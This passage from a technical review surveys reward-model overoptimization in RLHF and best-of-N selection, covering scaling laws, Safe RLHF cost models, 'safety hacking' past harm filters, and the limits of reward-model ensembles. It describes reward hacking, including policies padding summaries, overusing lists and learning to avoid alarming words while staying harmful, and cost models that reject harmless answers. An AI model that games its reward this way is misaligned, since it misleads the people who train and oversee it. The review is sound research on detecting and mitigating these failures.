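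The problem is probably worse with human raters than the study suggests. In the study, the gold model defines the truth, so there is no gap between what the labels measure and what people want. The proxies and the gold model also came from the same family of language models, so they may share some errors that this design cannot detect.

The same curve appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied three methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the share of comparisons the models won rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about as well. With loose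 KL limits, the models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. A model's accuracy at ranking the preference pairs was only weakly related to the quality of its summaries.

Sometimes the true reward doesn't rise even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run on legal reasoning in which the proxy rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The proxy was badly chosen more than it was noisy, and more data of the same kind would not have fixed it.

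*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-N selection with an imperfect proxy must eventually lower the true reward. It proposes tuning the selection strength to stop near the point where the true reward peaks.

### How much more optimization does extra data allow?

Very little, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows like

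√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence.

Their argument treats the true rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The policy has no information about the rest, so its expected reward cannot exceed that of the best of those 2pM. The maximum of that many normal draws is above the mean by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)), by the same rule that governs the optimizer's curse. By a separate argument, a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies.

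The gain can also come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when the data and the KL budget are large. If the M comparisons cover every pair among √(2M) responses, they determine the full ranking of those responses, or nearly so if the labels are noisy. Choosing the best of them then achieves this gain, since log √M is half of log M.

In practice, the KL budget K should grow in line with log(pM). Doubling the data then adds only 0.7 to the budget, and ten times the data adds 2.3. For best-of-N, ten times the data supports at most about ten times as many responses per prompt. The reward grows even more slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 11%.

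On its own, the theory predicts that the gain levels off once K passes this point. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the posterior mean, which is right on average for whatever response the policy chooses. The true reward falls only if the proxy overrates responses it has little data on, as ordinary reward models often do.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They optimized against each proxy using best-of-N and exponential reweighting, an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any amount of optimization. The table shows how well four growth rules fitted the reweighting results,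 where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Gain grows like | 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 4 billion, exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| log M | 0.988 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| √M | 0.795 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| M | 0.564 | 0.527 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between log M and √(log M). The two fit equally well with the smallest proxy, and √(log M) fit clearly better only with the larger proxies and exact labels. In both cases, growth slows quickly as M increases.

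These peaks are also better than a developer could expect, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to choose the best stopping point. They did not test human preferences or train a policy. The theory also assumes that nobody uses earlier results to choose which pairs to compare, so collecting new comparisons on the optimized policy's responses might work better than the rule suggests.

### Safe RLHF and its cost model

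Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, does collect new data as the policy changes. It trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgments of harm. For a pair of responses in which annotators found the first more harmful, the cost model's training loss is

−log S(C₁ − C₂) − log S(s₁C₁) − log S(s₂C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the estimated costs, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term ranks the pair, and the other two set the zero point, as if annotators had also compared each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

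Dai and colleagues first formulated a constraint requiring every response to have an estimated harm score of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they limited the average score instead. An average can hide serious failures. If nine responses score −2 and the tenth scores 10, the average is −0.8, which is within a limit of zero. A later method, HC-RLHF, adds a statistical safety test to the limit on the average.

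Researchers trained the language model Alpaca-7B in three rounds. In the second and third, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers, added them to the data and trained new reward and cost models. The share of responses that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of its test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, and about 85% in the later rounds. The later data came from a safer version of the language model and harder prompts, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

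This is good evidence that the whole procedure works, at least on prompts like those in the evaluation, but weaker evidence about how far a policy can safely optimize against one fixed cost model. Gao and colleagues' formula gives some reason to think the fresh data mattered. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds with a new reward model each time, and α and β stay the same, the true reward under the formula is βd · log k higher than if the policy had covered that distance in one round.

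Developers can also apply the same trade-off without retraining the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) finds the penalty λ on a small set of prompts, then uses best-of-N to pick the response with the highest r̂ − λĉ. Raising λ never raises the average estimated cost of the ideal policy for that score, so a simple search finds the value that meets the limit on that cost. The method takes the cost model as given, so the limit applies to the estimated cost ĉ, not the true cost.

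### When harmless text looks harmful

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response recommends calling a locksmith. The cost model rated this harmless answer as unsafe. It also gave an unsafe rating to a refusal that called the requested act "dangerous and unethical".

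To measure the problem, they collected Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts and had human experts check those that each cost model passed. They trained their own cost model on 2,500 examples labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons.

| Cost model | Responses passed | Safe according to the experts | Unsafe according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 72 |

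The experts found 714 safe responses, but Safe RLHF's model passed only 86 responses in total, so it must have rejected at least 628 safe ones. Despite this strictness, about 8.5% of the responses it passed were unsafe, only slightly below the other model's 9.2%. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, it scored 0.07 on the same language model's responses, while human judges scored 0.89.

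Pandit and colleagues blame the pairwise comparisons. Five responses to a prompt have five safety labels but ten pairs, and the imbalance grows with the number of responses. Suppose two responses are both safe, but annotators always find the second slightly more harmful. If the first response's cost is fixed at −0.9 and there are two comparisons for every label, the loss is lowest when the second response's cost is about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

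The example depends on that fixed cost of −0.9. If training could lower the first response's cost to −3, the same calculation would put the second at about −1.1, and both would be classified as safe. So the comparisons can cause this error, but they don't have to, and the example doesn't show that they caused the errors in the table.

A cost model that overestimates harm mainly makes the language model less helpful. Pandit and colleagues also raise the more dangerous possibility that a cost model assigns a low cost to harmful text that contains no alarming words. A policy optimized against such a model could learn to avoid those words while still producing harmful text.

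Pandit and colleagues also trained a language model with their own cost model. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, the cost model rated 106 of its responses safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. Because the same cost model had guided the training, this comparison probably overstates their method's advantage. Human judges also found an advantage, but a much smaller one. In a comparison on 1,172 prompts, they found the model's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

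### Harmful responses that pass the filter

Many systems use a harm score as a filter. They draw N responses, discard those that a safety model classifies as unsafe, and return the remaining response with the highest reward. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) call it "safety hacking" when the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe.

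Selecting a harmful response takes two errors. The filter has to let some harmful responses through, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. The reward model then has to rank one of them above every safe response, and a larger N can make this more likely, which they call amplification.

Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, passes the filter and gets a higher reward than any safe response. The program returns a harmful response if any of its N draws is such a response, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

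| Responses drawn | Chance of returning a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If the program instead picked at random among the responses that passed, the chance would stay at about 0.1% for every N.

In general, if such responses make up a share ε of all responses, drawing (1/ε) · log(1/δ) responses is enough for best-of-N to return a harmful one with probability at least 1 − δ. Good average accuracy does not prevent this. The filter in the example is wrong about only one response in 1,000, and the reward model's error can be even smaller because best-of-N uses only the ranking. If the safe and harmful responses are equally good, overrating the harmful ones by any amount ranks them first.

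Harmful responses don't need to beat every possible safe response, only the safe ones in the sample. For any reward level t, let a be the probability that a response is safe, passes and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for harmful responses. The program is certain to return a harmful response if at least one harmful response that passed scores above t and no safe one does. This gives a lower bound:

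chance of returning a harmful response ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

With a = 0.0001, b = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the bound is 57%. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 as N grows if harmful responses become sufficiently more common than safe ones at the highest reward levels. This happens if reward errors are normally distributed, true rewards lie in a limited range, and the errors vary more among the harmful responses that pass than among the safe ones.

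Wachi and colleagues simulated this effect. In their simulation, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are harmful and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The harmful responses have a lower true reward, but the error in their estimated reward has a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with 0.2 for the safe ones. When at least one response passes, the program returns a harmful one 2.3% of the time with N = 1 and 99.96% of the time with N = 8,192. When both groups had the same small error, a larger N made the program safer, and by N = 32 it returned no harmful responses.

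### How large is the effect in real language models?

With a real filter, the effect was much weaker and depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 prompts, most designed to elicit harm. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, then used Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF, to rank those that passed. They counted a response as unsafe if a separate classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, labeled it unsafe.

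| Filter and reward model | Unsafe responses returned, N = 1 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| ShieldGemma and Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

In the first row, at N = 256, only 1.6 points of the 13.4% come from cases where no safe response passed. In the other 11.7 points (the parts are rounded), a safe response passed but the program returned an unsafe one because it had a higher reward.

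Replacing Beaver with Skywork, another reward model, reversed the trend, although the responses, the filter and the safety labels were the same. A plausible explanation, which Wachi and colleagues did not test, is that Beaver's annotators judged helpfulness separately from harm, so a full answer to a harmful request could count as more helpful than a refusal. Dai and colleagues, who trained Beaver, give the example of an answer to "How to become a serial killer", which is more helpful but less safe than a refusal. Training on such judgments does not teach a reward model to give a lower score to a harmful response that the filter has missed.

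The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, so some of the increase may be safe responses that it mislabeled as harmful. The prompts were hostile, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. N stopped at 256, so Skywork's good result does not guarantee safety at larger N.

### Limiting the concentration

Amplification requires the program to put most of its probability on a few high-scoring responses, so one remedy is to spread that probability out. Wachi and colleagues' version, constrained pessimistic sampling, picks at random among the responses that passed, with the weights

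weight = max(0, (r̂ − t)/s)

The program first limits r̂ to a fixed range, then chooses the cutoff t so that the weights average 1, the weight every response would have in a purely random pick. A larger constant s makes the weights more equal.

Let κ be the share of harmful responses among those that pass. For any selection rule, Wachi and colleagues prove that

chance of returning a harmful response ≤ κ + √(χ² · κ(1 − κ))

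where χ² is another measure of how far the rule moves from a random pick. It equals Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1, where P is the rule's distribution and Q is that of the random pick. For constrained pessimistic sampling, χ² is at most the width of the reward range divided by s, whatever N is. With a range of 4 and s = 1, as in the simulation, and κ = 0.1%, the limit is 6.4%. The earlier example reached 63% at N = 1,000 and kept rising.

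A step in their proof gives a stricter limit for this method. No weight can exceed 1 plus the range divided by s, which comes to 5 here. At most 0.5% of the method's responses can therefore be harmful, five times the rate in a random pick.

Neither bound helps much when the filter is poor. If 9% of the responses that pass are harmful, the general bound is 66% and the stricter one is 45%. The method also doesn't identify which of the remaining responses are harmful. In the simulation, it kept the rate at or below 2.4%, but with Skywork it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. Skywork tended to rank safe responses higher, and spreading out the probability lost part of that advantage.

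A similar experiment with robots allowed a cleaner check, because a simulator can show exactly which actions are unsafe. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu et al., 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model proposed N short sequences of movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors predicted which would be safe and useful. In one test, the program kept only the sequences that looked safe and chose the most useful. The chosen sequence was actually unsafe in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. When no sequence looks safe, the program chooses nothing. This happens less often with a larger N, which may explain part of the rise.

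Over all 60 tasks, searching more still helped slightly when the program weighed predicted safety against usefulness. The share of attempts with a safety violation fell from 10.3% at N = 1 to 9.1% at N = 75. With a perfect simulator it fell to 4.5%, so the simulator's errors removed about four fifths of the benefit. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores recovered some of the lost benefit. At the best settings that Khattar and colleagues report for each kind of error, the violation rate was 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary best-of-N, but no single setting was best for every kind of error.

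## Do ensembles of reward models prevent the exploitation of errors?

Ensembles make errors harder to exploit, but not impossible, because all the models in an ensemble can make the same mistake. Developers use ensembles hoping that separately trained models will err differently. Then if one model wrongly gives a bad response a high score, the others probably won't, so disagreement is a sign that the score is unreliable.

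### Three ways to combine the scores

If k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_k, there are three common ways to turn them into one reward:

mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

mean minus variance: r̄ − λ · (average of (rᵢ − r̄)²)

The constant λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose five models score two responses:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
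|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.7, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The mean selects A because of a single score of 7. The other two rules, which are more cautious, select B, on which the models agree. When the scores measure harm, the cautious rules take the highest estimate or add a margin, as with cost critics.

The two cautious rules make sense only if the models have the same zero point. As with cost models, training on pairwise comparisons alone doesn't provide one. If one model's scores are all 5 points higher than the others', the minimum will almost never come from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

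### A test with simulated preferences

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the three rules using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model in place of human judges. Each ensemble had five much smaller reward models that differed only in the random starting weights of their final scoring layer and the order of their training data, which was otherwise the same. In some tests, the researchers mislabeled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

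In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models, and up to about 75% higher when some labels were wrong. Quality never fell when the ensembles used the minimum or variance rule, but it did fall when they used the mean and some labels were wrong.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced quality a lot.

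With the wrong labels, the variance between the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean had apparently moved toward responses that only some of the models overrated, which suggests why caution helped.

### Different fine-tuning or different pretraining

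Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also tested how different the models need to be. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on a narrower task such as predicting preferences. A number called a seed determines the random choices made in both stages. The researchers pretrained five models with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

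On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, ranked pairs of summaries correctly 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores differed on summaries that one of them had selected. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those choices 2.63, and models from other runs scored them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when a model with different pretraining did the scoring, compared with about a ninth when only the fine-tuning differed.

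Ensembles with different pretraining also worked better. The table shows results for summaries under the mean rule. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an unoptimized one. The last two columns give the average score the larger model gave after reinforcement learning.

| Reward used | Win rate, best of 64 (3 billion parameters) | Score, KL penalty 0.03 (770 million) | Score, KL penalty 0.01 (770 million) |
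|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 1.85 | 2.04 |

Loosening the KL penalty lowered quality for single reward models and for ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining, but raised it for ensembles whose members had different pretraining. With the smallest reward models, the score fell even for ensembles with different pretraining, from −0.34 to −0.82.

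The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated the responses with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. Its ratings favored the ensembles too, but showed more cases in which stronger optimization made the responses worse.

In this study the choice of rule mattered little, and the mean usually performed best or close to it. Coste and colleagues had found a clear advantage for cautious rules, but they searched up to 12,500 responses, compared with 64 here, and added wrong labels. Both differences increase the chance of finding a response that one model badly overrates.

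### Errors that every model shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how reinforcement learning had changed the responses. They found several kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles had not prevented:

- When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original. Annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
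- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

In each case, the individual models rewarded the same habit, so combining their scores didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move a policy into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

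A simple formula shows the limit. Suppose model i's error on a response is c + uᵢ, where c is the same for all the models and uᵢ is specific to one. If these parts are independent and average zero, then, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show:

variance of the averaged error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

average variance between the models' scores = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k

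Adding reward models to an ensemble reduces only the errors specific to each model. Disagreement between the models contains no information about the error they all share, and a search over responses can exploit that shared error because it varies from response to response.

Suppose Var(c) and Var(u) are both 0.5, so a single model's error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are normally distributed and the program picks the best of 1,000 equally good responses, the results are:

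| Models in the ensemble | Standard deviation of the averaged error | Average overestimate of the chosen response | Average variance between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.24 | none |
| 5 | 0.77 | 2.51 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 2.35 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 2.29 | 0.50 |

Five models remove less than a quarter of the overestimate, and adding more would never remove as much as a third. If the models' errors had no shared component, five models would reduce the overestimate to 1.45.

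Cautious rules can even make a shared error more harmful. Suppose all five models overrate response C by about 2 points, while their errors on response D differ but average zero:

| Response | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| D | 2.5 | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

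All three rules give the worse response, C, the higher score because the models happen to make the same mistake. The margin is 0.5 points with the mean, 0.75 with the variance rule and 1.4 with the minimum.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. If a response's true quality were 2 points higher and every model's error 2 points lower, the scores would be the same. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as a human judgment or a correct answer.

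*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a similar result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy optimized against the ensemble's mean approaches that of a policy optimized against the average of all possible members. With k models in the ensemble, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. If that average is right, the policy approaches the best result possible for a given KL penalty, but adding models does not remove any bias in the average. The theorem is little help in deciding how many models to use, because the constant in front of 1/√k can be enormous when the KL penalty is small.

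### How independent are real models?

Models from different developers still share many errors. Afrin and Shihab found that four judges carried about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. If the judges' errors are equally large, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between them, at which even an unlimited number of judges would carry only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The judges may be somewhat more independent than this, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned model, and noise in that model is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the judges.

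They also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems with known solutions. Averaging all five judges picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the judge that had looked best beforehand. The minimum and the variance rule both reached 10.8%, but the difference from the mean was well within the margin of error. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%, so every rule missed most of the possible gain. The answers came from a small model that was right only about 3% of the time, which makes this an unusually hard selection problem.

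*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model with the average confidence of four language models, from four different families, that its solution was correct. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so the ensemble was less independent than it could have been. The experiment also tested only the mean of the evaluators' scores.

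### One expression behind the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the three rules are limits or approximations of one expression. The paper treats the reward r for a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p can give every model's score the same probability.

An imaginary opponent may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but must pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

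minimum over Q of: (average of r under Q) + β · KL(Q‖p)

The opponent's best choice is to multiply the probability of each score by e^(−r/β) and rescale, which puts more weight on low scores. Substituting this choice gives

cautious reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average under p. When β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much, and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the opponent can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

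For response A, with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the expression and its approximation give:

| β | Exact expression | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.82 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | −17.00 |

The approximation works when β is large. When β is small, it gives A a value far below A's lowest score, because one unusually high score lowers the result as if very low scores were just as likely.

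Using the mean score assumes that uncertainty doesn't matter, and using the minimum assumes that the true reward could be as low as the most pessimistic model's score. The variance rule assumes that the scores are roughly normal. None of these rules corrects an error that all the models share, since adding c to every score raises the exact expression by c, whatever the value of β.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the KL penalty already used in training, so that λ needs no separate tuning. This can require far more caution than developers have used. With Coste and colleagues' KL penalty of 0.01, λ would be 50, whereas they used 0.1 when they measured disagreement. β and the KL penalty serve different purposes, and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that they need not be equal. Their paper contains no experiments that could show whether they should be.

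The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five normally distributed scores, the estimate is typically off by about 71%. Optimization can exploit this error too, because it favours responses on which the models happen to agree.

### Cheaper ensembles

Running a full ensemble of large reward models takes a lot of compute, since every model has to score every response. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, instead used one language model with three separate scoring layers and took the lowest of the three scores. In reinforcement learning against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, this prevented overoptimization about as well as three full models did. However, the three full models also started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't show that extra scoring layers can replace an ensemble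 of separately pretrained models.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, merge several specialized parts into one reward model. They make eight copies of certain layers. One copy processes every input, while the others learn to specialize. After training, they take a weighted average of the copies' parameters. The merged model runs as fast as a single model, whereas an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long per batch. Training took about two hours, compared with four hours for the ensemble.

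Fu and Xue trained policies with each kind of reward and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the responses. The number of specialized copies active for each word or word fragment during training made a difference:

| Merged model against a four-model ensemble | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 active copies, against the mean | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
| 6 active copies, against the mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
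| 6 active copies, against the minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| 6 active copies, against mean minus variance | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The merged model roughly matched the ensemble and took a quarter of the resources to run. But its advantage over the mean depended on the number of active copies, and all the reward models in this comparison were small. The merged model also didn't eliminate reward hacking, since its gold score fell somewhat after peaking.

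### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Two methods from 2026 try to measure reliability using a single reward model. Both adjust a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and learns from each response's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below the group's average.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range for each score, then use conformal prediction to adjust the range's width. A wide range means that the score is unreliable. They multiply each response's advantage by its own shrinkage weight,

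signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the signal variance reflects real differences within the group and the noise variance comes from the width of the response's range. If the signal variance is 10, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 91% of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 90 keeps 10%.

Pan and colleagues tested how well different methods identify reliable scores. For each method, they took the half of the test data where its predictions were most certain and measured the share of the variation in human or AI ratings that those predictions explained.

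| Dataset | Ensemble of separate models | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The method clearly beat the ensemble on ordinary test data, but that is weak evidence of how well it will do on the outputs an optimizer chooses. The same is true of conformal margins in engineering design. Pan and colleagues leave a broader evaluation of policies trained with the method to future work.

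Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a method called SignCert-PO in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage*. For each response, the method calculates Δ, the smallest change in the weights of the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign of the response's advantage. It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold. With ε = 0.1, a response with Δ = 0.5 keeps 80% of its advantage, while one with Δ = 0.05 has its advantage reversed.

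They compared this with ordinary training on a single reward model and with a three-model ensemble that used the variance rule. The table shows how often a stronger model preferred the policy's response over a human-written one.

| Task and policy | Single reward model | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
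| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO beat the ensemble in all six settings, and on summaries the ensemble did worse than a single model. The comparison put the ensemble at a disadvantage because its three models were smaller, to keep its total size similar. Using larger models didn't help in the one setting where Ono and colleagues tried it, but they didn't test an ensemble with different pretraining.

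SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty to 0.001, true quality collapsed with both their method and ordinary training. The method also can't detect an error that persists under small changes to the reward model. If a model strongly overrates answers written as lists, small changes won't flip the sign of those answers' advantages, and the policy will keep learning to write lists.

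## How much pessimism is worth its cost?

Pessimism means choosing by a cautious bound, such as the estimated harm plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It is worthwhile when underestimating harm is much worse than overestimating it, or when nobody has a prior reliable enough to correct the estimates by shrinkage. A company that uses such a bound will reject some good options because it knows too little about them.

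### When the mean is the wrong guide

Suppose a company has already shrunk its estimates toward a sound prior and has two chatbots left:

| Chatbot | Posterior mean harm | Standard deviation | Mean plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 0.9 points | 4.3% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 1.6 points | 4.8% |

The mean favours chatbot 2, and the cautious bound favours chatbot 1. Any margin above 0.29 standard deviations is enough to change the choice.

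If the prior is right, shrinkage has already removed the optimizer's curse, and adding a margin only makes the forecast too high. The company should then use the mean, as long as each harmful answer does the same damage regardless of how many there are.

The margin makes sense if unexpected harm is worse. Suppose each harmful answer needs a follow-up by a doctor. The company can book follow-ups in advance for a price of 1 each, whether it uses them or not, and pays a higher price h for any it didn't book. The cheapest plan leaves a probability of 1/h that it has booked too few. If the uncertainty is normal, the expected bill per 100 answers is the mean plus k standard deviations, where

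k = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z chosen so that 1 − Φ(z) = 1/h

| Price of an unbooked follow-up | k | Expected bill, chatbot 1 | Expected bill, chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 2.6 | 0.99 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Chatbot 1 becomes the better choice once a surprise case is about 1.2 times as bad as a planned one. Adding one standard deviation is the right rule when a surprise case is about 2.6 times as bad.

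A strict limit can favour either chatbot, depending on where it is set. With a limit of 5%, chatbot 1 has a 4% chance of being over it and chatbot 2 has a 13% chance. With a limit of 3%, the chances are 67% and 55%, so chatbot 2 is more likely to comply even though its estimate is more uncertain. Applying the cautious bound would rule out both.

### The price in rejected options

In an earlier example, 90 of 100 candidates were one standard deviation of the noise (σ) above the limit and 10 were one σ below it. The table shows what happens if the company approves only candidates whose estimate plus a margin is under the limit.

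| Margin | Good candidates approved | Bad candidates approved | Cost ratio that justifies this margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 14.3 | 0.1 |
| 1σ | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2σ | 1.6 | 0.12 | 6 |
| 3σ | 0.2 | 0.003 | 45 |

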